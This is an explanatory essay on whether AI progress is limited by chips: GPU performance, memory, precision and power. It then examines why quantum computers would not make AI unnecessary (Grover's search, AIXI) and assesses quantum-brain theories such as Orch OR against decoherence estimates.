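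The doubling has also slowed. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 has 21 billion transistors, and its H100 of 2022 has 80 billion in the same area, a doubling about every 2.6 years. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, but only because Nvidia joined two pieces of silicon, each close to the largest size the manufacturing equipment can print. Each piece has just 30 per cent more transistors than the H100. On-chip memory cells have shrunk even more slowly. The chip manufacturer TSMC's cells are no smaller in one widely used version of its 3-nanometre process than in the 5-nanometre process before it.

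Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers can add only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, circuits that multiply small matrices, high-bandwidth memory, a unit for faster data transfers, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. But Nvidia's V100 already had the first three, so if we compare it with later chips at 16 bits, only the data-transfer unit on his list could help explain the difference. The table gives Nvidia's published peak figures.

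| Chip | 16-bit FLOP/s | Power | FLOP per joule | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 300 W | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 TB/s |
| A100 (2020) | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 400 W | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 TB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 700 W | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.4 TB/s |
| B200 (2024) | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 2.25 × 10¹² | 8 TB/s |

The B200 does 18 times as much arithmetic as the V100, and more than five times as much per joule. Prices vary between customers, but a B200 costs perhaps three or four times what a V100 did, so a dollar buys around five times as much arithmetic as it did seven years earlier. If performance per dollar had doubled every two years, a dollar would now buy eleven times as much. Memory bandwidth per dollar has improved only about two and a half times. GPUs have therefore kept improving since 2018, but more slowly than Moore's law, and memory has improved least.

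Nvidia began shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, in August 2026. The new manufacturing process fits only about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area, but Nvidia says the chip's memory bandwidth is 22 terabytes a second, nearly three times the B200's. Dettmers had listed better memory among the few improvements still to come, but he didn't expect it to change much.

His argument is stronger for precision. When engineers converted the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4, its score fell from 85 to 84 on a broad knowledge test and from 81 to 80 on difficult science questions, and rose from 89 to 91 on a mathematics competition, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*. The choice of format matters, since a model trained in a rival 4-bit format needed 36 per cent more text to reach the same error. These figures come from a company that sells 4-bit chips,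 but other developers are adopting 4-bit precision too. DeepSeek's V4 Pro already stores its weights in a mixture of 4 and 8 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*.

Going from 16 bits to 4 makes the arithmetic about four times faster on a B200. Going from 4 bits to 1 could at best make it another four times faster, and the number of bits can't be reduced further. Dettmers's research suggests that about 4 bits is already the best compromise, which fits Taalas's experience with 3-bit weights.

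### How much capacity is going to waste

Fu's main reply is that better software could get much more out of existing chips, even if chips stopped improving. According to Together AI, he estimates that training leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often uses only about 20 per cent of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and that inference often uses less than 10 per cent.

Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3* gives a figure of 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The difference probably comes from how each author defines full capacity. DeepSeek reported using 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, and 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run. That comes to roughly

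6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip. The chips were a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. DeepSeek therefore used about 35 per cent of the 16-bit capacity, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit capacity. It did most of the multiplications at 8 bits, so Fu's lower figure is the better guide to how much was left over.

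If a training run uses 20 per cent of its chips' capacity, perfect software could make it five times faster. In practice chips have to wait for data and for one another, so a twofold or threefold gain would be impressive. Outside estimates suggest that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold each year since about 2010. Even a threefold gain would equal less than a year of that growth, and engineers could make it only once.

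Inference seems to offer more room, but much of the idle capacity isn't available. The B300 in the example above was idle because its memory couldn't deliver the weights fast enough, which is the problem Dettmers describes. A programmer would have to make the chip read the weights less often; speeding up the arithmetic code wouldn't help. One way to do this is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Fu discusses it in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). He also says that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, have become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which could speed up this kind of work.

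Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, expects even larger gains. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing the model, the kernels and the chip together can combine several twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take between six and seven doublings that don't overlap. Dettmers would doubt this, because he thinks improvements in the same area usually overlap a good deal.

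He also calls the transformer "close to physically optimal", which may be true of how it moves data around a chip. But a much better way of learning may exist, since people learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a transformer needs.

Dettmers's own work shows how much software can improve a model without better chips. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes an eight-billion-weight model that solved almost none of the programming problems in SWE-bench. It often got function names slightly wrong when looking them up. Dettmers had his program replace each wrong name with the closest real one, and the score rose to 7 per cent. Similar repairs raised it to 24 per cent, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25. These repairs corrected clumsy mistakes, and there may not be many more gains that easy.

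Dettmers's essay points out that two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, built models that match the leading ones without enormous resources. He intends this as a warning to companies that have spent heavily on chips. But it also weakens his case against AGI, because if better methods can replace chips, AI could keep improving despite a limit on chips.

Fu also argues that the models of 2025 are weak evidence of what the newest hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips. Memory is one reason models lag behind hardware. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, while a rack of 72 closely linked B200-generation chips has nearly 14,000. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that a company can't offer a much larger model to all its users until it has enough of the new racks, so the first ones are more useful for training. A participant in the discussion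 objected that DeepSeek runs its V3 model across 320 GPUs in 40 separate servers, so a model doesn't have to fit into one closely linked group of chips.

### The first year of the deadline

Dettmers published his essay on 10 December 2025, so by December 2026 the shorter of his two deadlines has passed and the longer one is a year away. He was unimpressed by progress in 2025 and suspected a plateau. In 2026 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude contributed to the Riemann proof, so no plateau in ability has appeared yet. These results don't show that scaling was responsible, because better training methods could also explain much of the improvement.

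Computing clusters for AI have continued to grow. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, and Elon Musk's company xAI opened a cluster of 100,000. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was expected to have 400,000 to 500,000 chips of the B200 generation in 2026 and to draw about a gigawatt. At full speed, 450,000 B200s would perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Dettmers once estimated was needed to match a single brain. Even at 30 per cent of capacity, they could perform more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, over a hundred times the estimate for GPT-4's training.

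Most of this growth comes from spending. A fivefold gain in arithmetic per dollar over seven years is about 26 per cent a year, far short of the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. Developers have made up the difference mainly by buying more chips and running them for longer. If a training run cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost tripled every year, a run in 2030 would cost $243 billion. Many people who expect AGI soon also doubt that growth can continue at this rate much beyond 2030. Dettmers is therefore probably right that it will slow, but his estimate of one or two years looks too short.

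Manufacturing could slow the growth in computing power sooner. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that the AI boom began with a lot of spare capacity. Before ChatGPT came out in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Once AI companies have used up that capacity, further growth requires new factories. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, spent $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for the last three years of that spending. So the industry has the money to expand, but a new factory takes years to build, and TSMC would be left with unused capacity if demand collapsed.

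Memory is scarce too. In late 2025 SK Hynix, a leading memory manufacturer, said customers had already claimed all its 2026 output. Its competitor Micron announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so that it could supply data centres. The shortage fits Dettmers's view that memory is the bottleneck, but it also gives manufacturers a strong reason to produce more.

Electricity is a problem mostly because it takes so long to get. A gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $530 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a data centre of that size costs tens of billions to build and equip. Its owner could pay several times the usual price for electricity, but might still wait years for gas turbines or a connection to the grid. Sam Altman has said he wants a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Its output would add 52 gigawatts of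 demand a year, more than a tenth of average electricity use in the United States.

### Chips, brains and the physical minimum

Shortages can end, but any computer that erases information must use at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. For an ordinary operation on 16-bit numbers at body temperature, that minimum is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The table compares it with the energy per operation of a B200 at full speed and of a brain that uses 20 watts and does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

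| | Joules per operation | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 22 times as much |
| B200, 4-bit | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 times as much |
| Brain, at an assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 |
| Landauer's limit, for 16 bits | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 400,000 times less |

At 16 bits, the B200 uses about nine million times the minimum energy. Basic thermodynamics therefore leaves enormous room for better chips, but it doesn't show how to build them. A transistor needs far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and sending signals along a chip's wires takes energy too. Dettmers's objections concern wires and memory, so he could be right even though chips are far from Landauer's limit.

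The brain is more encouraging because it already exists, but its place in the table depends on the assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second. A B200 is already more efficient than a brain if the figure is 10¹³, but about 2,000 times less efficient if it is 10¹⁷. The comparison also assumes that an AI has to do roughly as many operations as a brain. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* makes a similar objection to Dettmers's earlier estimate, calling it more reasonable for whole brain emulation than for AGI.

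Dettmers thinks the brain's main advantage is that it packs so much computing into a small space. In an older forum comment, posting as tim_dettmers, he wrote that silicon this dense would overheat, and that manufacturers could hardly stack a few layers of memory economically. Stacking has since improved, and the B300 uses memory stacks of twelve layers. AI hardware can also take up more space than a brain. Dettmers argues that human brains can't grow any larger because a pregnant woman couldn't digest enough food to support two larger brains; this limit doesn't apply to a data centre, which can use more electricity.

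The cost of that electricity depends far more on how much computing a mind needs than on how chips compare with brains. If an artificial mind needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the chips ran at 20 per cent of capacity, it would need a little over two B200s, provided that many copies shared the memory for their weights. Those chips would use about 13 cents' worth of electricity an hour, so it would hardly matter that a brain needs a hundredth of the power. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would need more than two million chips and about $130,000 worth of electricity an hour.

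## Would quantum computers make AI unnecessary?

If chips limit what AI can do, a completely different kind of computer might seem to offer a way out. One argument goes further and concludes that quantum computers would leave nothing for AI to do:

1. Intelligence is a way of finding good answers without trying every possibility.
2. A quantum computer tries every possibility at once.
3. So anyone with a quantum computer can find good answers without any intelligence, artificial or otherwise.

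Nobody seems to have published a careful argument that quantum computers would make AI unnecessary. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel says the public asks him nearly the opposite, whether AI needs quantum computers to work.

The closest published claim is probably in *Quantum computing and AI* (1999) by Subhash Kak, then at Louisiana State University. Kak wrote that a quantum computer could process very many problems simultaneously, and that by solving problems then out of reach it would "bring about a revolution in AI". He was predicting that quantum computers would improve AI, not make it unnecessary. The claim that a quantum computer tries every possible solution at once is much more common. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that many popular articles give that impression.

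### What happens to all the possibilities

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the unit of quantum information, can be in a combination of the two called a superposition, which physicists write as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩.

The numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. The measurement destroys the superposition. If the result is 0, the qubit is now 0, and a second measurement reveals nothing more about a and b.

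Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two ways of reaching the same result can cancel each other out, an effect called interference. A simple example is the operation that Grover (1996) calls a "fair coin flip" in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*. A qubit that starts as 0 gets the amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and one that starts as 1 gets 1/√2 and −1/√2. Either way, a measurement would show 0 or 1 with equal probability.

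Applying the operation twice to a 0, without measuring in between, always gives 0, whereas an ordinary coin is still random after a second flip. The qubit can reach 1 by two routes, with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. It can also reach 0 by two routes, with amplitudes of 1/2 each, which add up to 1.

A group of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n zeros and ones. A group of 200 qubits has 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, amplitudes, and a single operation can change all of them. The popular picture is right that a programmer can put every possible answer to a problem into a superposition and test them all with about as many operations as an ordinary computer needs to test one.

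But measuring the result shows only one of the answers. Tad Hogg, whose essay appeared alongside Kak's, points out that testing the answers doesn't change their amplitudes. If one answer in a million is right, the measurement has a one-in-a-million chance of showing it. Picking an answer at random and testing it on an ordinary computer would have the same chance of success.

### Grover's algorithm

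To do better than a random guess, a programmer has to use interference to make the right answer's amplitude larger before anyone measures it. Lov Grover, then at Bell Labs, found a way to do this that works for almost any search. Suppose that exactly one of N items is right and that a program can recognise it. Every item starts with the amplitude 1/√N. The computer then repeats two operations. It changes the sign of the right item's amplitude, and it replaces every amplitude x with

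2A − x,

where A is the average of all the amplitudes. An amplitude below the average ends up the same distance above it, and the other way round.

With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The first operation changes the right item's amplitude to −1/2, which makes the average 1/4. The second operation changes the three wrong amplitudes to 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the right one to 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. After this single round, a measurement is certain to show the right item.

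Longer lists take more rounds. With a million items, the amplitudes start at 0.001, and each of the early rounds adds about 0.002 to the right item's amplitude. It takes about 785 rounds to bring the probability of the right item close to 1, compared with an average of 500,000 tests for an ordinary computer that checks the items one by one. For a list of N items, the number of rounds is about (π/4)√N. This reduction from N steps to about the square root of N is called a quadratic speed-up.

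Hogg gives an example with 20 yes-or-no variables, where 24 of the roughly one million combinations are solutions. Random guessing would take 43,691 tries on average, while Grover's algorithm takes 164 steps. After the 164th step, the chance of success starts to fall. Measuring the state to check progress would destroy the superposition, so the user has to work out the number of steps in advance or try several different numbers.

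### Why blind search can't be faster

A quantum algorithm that can search only by testing items can't do much better than Grover's. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues prove this in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996). According to Aaronson, they had the result in 1994, before Grover found his algorithm.

Their proof starts with an algorithm that searches a list containing no right item. Each test is spread over the list, with some share of its probability on each item. After T tests the shares add up to T, so at least one of the N items has received a total share of no more than T/N. Suppose someone now secretly makes that item the right one. Bennett and colleagues show that if the changed answers had a total share of w, the change can move the computer's final state by a distance of at most √(T × w). In this case, that is

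√(T × T/N) = T/√N.

If T is much smaller than √N, the final state is almost the same as it would be if the list had no right item, so no measurement can reliably tell the two cases apart.

Aaronson explains that this limit comes from the linearity of quantum mechanics. Until someone makes a measurement, the new amplitudes are sums of fixed multiples of the old ones, so a tiny part of the superposition can't suddenly grow to dominate the rest. Some hypothetical non-linear versions of quantum mechanics would allow that, and a computer that used them could search enormously faster. Physicists have found no sign that nature works that way.

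Another paper by Grover, *Quantum computers can search arbitrarily large databases by a single query*, allows one query to cover many items, so it is not the refutation its title suggests. With such queries, even an ordinary computer would need only about 20 to search a million items, because it could repeatedly ask which half of the remaining items contains the right one. But for most hard problems, answering those queries is about as difficult as the search itself.

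The proof doesn't cover algorithms that use structure in the problem. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that breaks large numbers into their prime factors exponentially faster than any known method for an ordinary computer. Mind Matters (2019), an opinion site, is therefore wrong to claim that quantum computers can provide only a quadratic speed-up.

It is less clear whether structure can help as much with NP-complete problems, a large family that includes many scheduling and planning tasks. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Aaronson describes one candidate, the quantum adiabatic algorithm, which puts a physical system into its lowest-energy state and then slowly changes the forces on it until the lowest-energy state represents the answer. This works if the change is slow enough. The algorithm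 is exponentially faster than a standard classical method on some problems, but researchers have proved that it takes exponentially long on others. Most experts doubt that any quantum algorithm can solve all NP-complete problems quickly, but nobody has proved it impossible.

### Two hundred yes-or-no choices

A 3SAT problem with 200 yes-or-no choices gives an idea of how much a quadratic speed-up helps. Each condition in a 3SAT problem mentions three of the choices and requires at least one of them to go a particular way. For example, a condition on a dinner party might be that Ann comes, Bob comes or Carol stays at home.

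A computer can do much better than trying every combination. Three yes-or-no choices can be made in eight ways, and each condition rules out one of the eight. For 200 choices, a program that works through the conditions and tries only the seven remaining ways for each would need at most about 7^(200/3), or 2 × 10⁵⁶, combinations, several thousand times fewer than 2²⁰⁰. Better methods need about 1.3ⁿ steps for n choices, according to Aaronson in *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*.

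The table assumes that both kinds of computer perform an idealised 10⁹ steps a second.

| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every combination | 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁴³ years |
| Grover's algorithm | (π/4) × 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹³ years |
| Clever classical method | 1.3²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10²² | 2 million years |
| Clever method combined with Grover's algorithm | 1.3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 4 minutes |

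Grover's algorithm by itself would take more than two thousand times the age of the universe. An ordinary computer with a clever method would finish about 16 million times sooner. Combining the two gives by far the best result, and Aaronson thinks this is possible for many NP-complete problems but not necessarily all. So someone with a quantum computer would still need a clever method.

These times are rough estimates. The figure of 1.3ⁿ is for the worst case, and programs often solve typical problems much faster. It also leaves out constant factors, which could make the number of steps many times larger. Real quantum computers are far slower than 10⁹ steps a second, partly because they have to keep correcting errors. At a thousand steps a second, the four minutes would become eight years. Quantum computers also gain less from working in parallel. Dividing a list among a million machines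 makes the search a million times faster on ordinary computers but only a thousand times faster on quantum ones, because each quantum computer gets just a quadratic speed-up on its own part.

In 2023 the physicists Miles Stoudenmire and Xavier Waintal argued that Grover's algorithm has no general advantage. A user has to give the quantum computer a program that tests possible answers, and a classical computer could examine the same program. If the program is one line that accepts only the number zero, for instance, reading it reveals the answer without a search. Aaronson replies that experts have long known this and that examining the program doesn't help with every problem. In CircuitSAT, for example, the task is to find an input that makes a given circuit of logic gates output 1, and nobody has found a classical method that is even slightly better than trying every input.

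Engineers even design some problems to have no useful structure, such as SHA-256, the scrambling function that Bitcoin relies on. The blogger rpoliselit calculates that a quantum computer as fast as the whole Bitcoin network would need more than 300 billion years to search SHA-256's possible values with Grover's algorithm.

### A search needs a test

The argument also wrongly treats intelligence as a kind of search. Some intelligent work is search, but a search needs a test for the right answer. Without one, Grover's algorithm cannot identify the amplitude whose sign it should flip.

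For some tasks, such as factoring a number or proving a theorem in Lean, a program can check whether an answer is correct. But no program reliably recognises a good essay or a kind reply to a grieving friend. Anyone who could write one that judged these things as well as a person does would already have solved much of the problem of building AGI.

Even with a perfect way to judge essays, a quantum computer couldn't produce a good one by searching through every possible text. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible texts of 1,000 letters and spaces, which is well under a page. Grover's quantum search algorithm would need about 10⁷¹⁶ steps to find the single best one. The search would be shorter if many of the texts were good, but nearly all of them are gibberish.

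Search can't supply missing facts either. Nothing in a list of the eight common blood types shows which one a patient has, so a quantum computer can't find the answer by searching the list, and somebody has to test the patient's blood.

Training a neural network is a search for good weights, but it doesn't try every possible setting. The network with 100 billion weights described earlier, stored at 16 bits each, has 2^(1.6 × 10¹²) possible settings. Grover's algorithm would need roughly 2^(8 × 10¹¹) steps to find one particular setting, while training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training is so much faster because the program uses the network's errors to correct the weights. It doesn't need to find the best possible weights, and usually doesn't.

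Mind Matters overlooks this when it argues that AI needs an exponential speed-up to really improve because optimising a neural network is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems). AI has improved enormously since 2019 without such a speed-up, because developers accept a network that is good enough.

Hogg noticed another reason why Grover's algorithm is a poor substitute for learning. The algorithm speeds up methods that make many attempts, each with a small chance of success. Other methods spend most of their time learning and then find the answer quickly. They have no chance of producing an answer while they are learning, so the algorithm has nothing to amplify during that time.

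Kak's example of protein folding shows the difference between search and learning. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Kak cited an estimate that a fast computer would need 10¹²⁷ years to find the shape of a chain of 100 amino acids. Since real proteins fold within seconds, he suggested that nature uses quantum mechanics to fold them and that a quantum computer could find their shapes too. But even with a quadratic speed-up, the search would take more than 10⁵⁰ years at any realistic speed. Aaronson's simpler explanation is that proteins probably evolved to fold easily. An artificial protein that represented a hard mathematical problem might not fold quickly.

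Ordinary computers have since become very good at predicting how natural proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of known structures that took fifty years to assemble (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026, *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*). It didn't need to search through all the possible shapes, but it still does less well where known structures are scarce.

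### AIXI, or intelligence with unlimited computing

The argument is right that much of the cleverness in AI goes into saving computation. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, who later proposed the measure of universal intelligence with Shane Legg, described an ideal agent, AIXI, that doesn't need to save any.

AIXI keeps a record of everything it has done and observed, including the rewards it received. It considers every program that would have produced exactly those observations, and treats each one as a possible description of the world. It also considers every plan, where a plan specifies what to do in each situation that might arise. It gives a plan p the score

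Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(p, q), over all programs q that fit the record.

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and R(p, q) is the total reward plan p would earn if q described the world correctly. AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, adds the result to its record and starts again.

Suppose a light has alternated between on and off a hundred times. One program that fits this record makes the light alternate forever, while another makes it alternate a hundred times and then stay off. The second program is longer because it has to specify when to stop, and each extra bit halves its weight. AIXI therefore gives more weight to the prediction that the light will keep alternating, which is also what most people would expect.

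No computer can run AIXI exactly, because working out which programs fit the record can require knowing whether a program will ever produce its next output. Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Hutter therefore described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. An ordinary computer with enough time could run it, and its code would be short. But the number of programs doubles with every bit of length. With a limit of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, there are around 10³⁰¹ programs. A quadratic speed-up would reduce that to 10¹⁵⁰ steps at best, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

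Unlimited computing power would make AI easy to write, but people would still need it. A short program like AIXI would be enough, and nobody would need to invent clever methods. That program would itself be an AI, because it would learn from experience, make predictions and plan. By Legg and Hutter's measure, no agent could be more intelligent than AIXI.

AIXI would still need experience to learn from and somebody to decide what to reward. Even then, it might not behave sensibly. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that, with a badly chosen language, AIXI can stick to a useless plan forever.

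### Problems no computer can solve

Quantum computers can't solve problems that Turing proved unsolvable, although some writers have hoped they could. This hypothetical ability to go beyond Turing machines is called hypercomputation. An ordinary computer with enough time can simulate a quantum computer by writing down the amplitudes and calculating how each operation changes them. If a quantum computer could determine whether any given program will ever stop, an ordinary computer could do so too by simulating it, and Turing proved that this is impossible.

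The list of amplitudes has about 10¹⁵ entries for 50 qubits, and for 300 qubits it has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the simulation doesn't need to store the whole list. Each final amplitude is a sum of contributions from all the routes that lead to it, so the computer can calculate one contribution at a time, add it to a running total and reuse the memory. Bennett and colleagues cite a proof along these lines by two of them, Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani. The simulation may take exponentially longer than the quantum computation, but it needs only a modest amount of memory.

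An amplitude can have infinitely many decimal places, but this does not let a quantum computer produce an answer that no program could calculate. Somebody would first have to set the amplitude with infinite precision, and measuring a qubit yields only one bit. Estimating an amplitude to 20 decimal places would take around 10⁴⁰ measurements, each on a freshly prepared qubit.

Mind Matters argues that AI needs hypercomputation because all AI is a form of Solomonoff induction, the method of weighting programs by length that AIXI uses to make predictions. On this view, real progress would require a "halting oracle", a device that could tell whether any given program stops. Nobody can carry out the ideal method exactly, but that doesn't mean approximations to it are useless, since people can't carry it out either and still learn.

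### Whether AI makes quantum computers unnecessary

The reverse claim, that AI could make quantum computers unnecessary, has more support from scientists. Edd Gent argued in *MIT Technology Review* that AI might take over much of the work in physics and chemistry that researchers had intended for quantum computers. McKendrick (2024) summarises the case in *Could AI Make Quantum Computing Unnecessary?*

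To describe a material exactly, a physicist needs an amplitude for every possible arrangement of its particles. If each particle can be in two states, every additional particle doubles the number of amplitudes. A neural network can replace the list of amplitudes with a formula that calculates the amplitude of any arrangement. A network with a million weights can represent far more than a million amplitudes if they follow a pattern it can capture. To find the material's lowest-energy state, a program adjusts the weights until the energy implied by the amplitudes is as low as it can get. Giuseppe Carleo, a physicist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology who works on such methods, says in McKendrick's article that they are rapidly becoming the leading technique for modelling materials with strong quantum properties.

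Matthias Troyer, who heads quantum computing at Microsoft, adds that quantum computers are so slow that their theoretical advantages disappear, and that it is difficult to get large amounts of data in and out of them. His objection about speed is strong for quadratic speed-ups. If each quantum step takes a million times as long as a classical one, Grover's algorithm is slower than a classical search when there are fewer than about 10¹² items. Slowness matters much less for exponential speed-ups, which some simulations in chemistry and physics may offer.

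The reply comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A neural network on ordinary chips is still a classical program, so if such networks could efficiently predict every quantum system, they could predict the output of a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm and so factor large numbers. Spiropulu and Neven say that a classical supercomputer would need trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number, and that about fifty years of research have produced no efficient classical method. Neven has an interest in the matter because he leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, but the belief that factoring is hard for classical computers is standard, though unproven, and much of modern encryption depends on it.

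A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm is highly artificial, though, and AI might still be able to predict everything that occurs naturally. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* considers this possibility and doesn't count Google's best-known demonstrations as evidence against it. In one of them, a chip took minutes to produce random samples that would take a classical computer an estimated 10²⁵ years. But the samples look featureless, and a second run gives a list that appears unrelated to the first, so there is no pattern for AI to predict.

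AI may also be able to solve many problems in chemistry, such as working out the electronic structure of FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. Complexity theory concerns how quickly difficulty grows as problems get larger, so it can't show that a single molecule is too hard. AI may mainly lack the right training data, which quantum computers could provide by simulating molecules that are difficult to measure. Spiropulu and Neven give a similar example from fusion research, where they estimate that collecting one second of experimental data on the fuel just before ignition would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A network trained on simulated data could then make predictions on ordinary chips, so scientists would need quantum computers only to produce the training data.

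AI on ordinary chips would fail to predict a measurable property of a natural system if that property were easy for a quantum computer to calculate but hard for a classical one in typical cases, even with training data. Google reports measuring a property like this on one of its own quantum chips while the chip ran random quantum circuits. How often similar properties occur in nature is an open question.

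## Does human-level AI need quantum computers?

Human-level AI might turn out to need quantum computers. Some people expect this because they believe human thinking relies on quantum effects that ordinary chips don't use. Others think ordinary chips could do the work in principle but would be too slow. These beliefs need different evidence, because whether the brain uses quantum effects doesn't determine whether AI would be practical on ordinary chips.

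### A quantum computer inside the neuron

Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem led him to look for a process in the brain that no Turing machine can carry out. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested looking in microtubules. These are hollow tubes, about 24 nanometres across, that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of the protein tubulin.

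In the 1990s Penrose and Hameroff developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It holds that a tubulin molecule can be in a superposition of two shapes, much like a qubit, and that many of them together perform a quantum computation. According to Penrose, a mass in two places at once bends space-time in two ways at once, which is unstable. The superposition therefore collapses by itself after a time of roughly

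t ≈ ħ/E,

where E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements. More tubulin means a larger E and an earlier collapse. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give half a second for a billion tubulins, which about a thousand neurons could supply if a tenth of their tubulin took part. In the theory, these collapses produce consciousness, and their outcomes are not something an algorithm could calculate.

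Standard quantum theory includes no collapse of this kind. Physics World reports that Catalina Curceanu, a physicist at the Frascati National Laboratory, and her colleagues looked for it with an underground detector. The simplest version of gravitational collapse would make charged particles give off faint radiation. The detector found none beyond the expected background, which rules out that version at the scale Orch OR would need. Penrose replied that his own version doesn't predict any radiation.

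### How long a superposition could last

A superposition lasts only while its surroundings carry no trace of which state the system is in. If a passing molecule bounces off the system differently depending on its state, the amplitudes can no longer interfere. This loss of interference is called decoherence, and it is why engineers keep many quantum computers close to absolute zero. The brain is warm, wet and full of moving ions, all of which promote decoherence.

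Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly it would happen there. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and resting would therefore have a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once. Each ion collides with its neighbours about 10¹⁴ times a second, and a single collision is enough to reveal where an ion is. The superposition would last about

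1 ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁴) = 10⁻²⁰ seconds,

while firing takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance that travels along the tube and is in two places at once. Even if nothing collides with it, the electric force on a nearby ion differs between the two cases. This gives a lifetime of

τ ≈ 4πε₀ a³ √(mkT) / (N q² s).

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of elementary charges q in the disturbance, and s is the distance between its two positions. The other symbols are physical constants. The result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds, still far too short to affect a neuron.

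Hagan and colleagues, who include Hameroff, agree with Tegmark about neurons but say he tested the wrong model of microtubules. He modelled superpositions of a travelling disturbance, whereas Orch OR requires superpositions of a protein's shape. They therefore reduce s from 24 nanometres to about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less. They also treat tubulin as having a positive and a negative end instead of a net charge, and account for how water weakens electric forces. With these changes, the calculated lifetime rises to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They calculate that if a gel of the protein actin shielded the microtubules, the lifetime could reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, long enough to affect a neuron.

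Most of the increase comes from the tiny value of s, which is hard to accept. Hagan and colleagues also assume that a change of shape moves the protein's mass by about a tenth of its radius, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. Using that distance in the formula, the lifetime without the gel falls back to about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ seconds. They object more convincingly that Tegmark's formula implies superpositions break down faster in colder surroundings, the opposite of what physicists observe. But their own figures come from a corrected version of the same formula, so this objection weakens those too.

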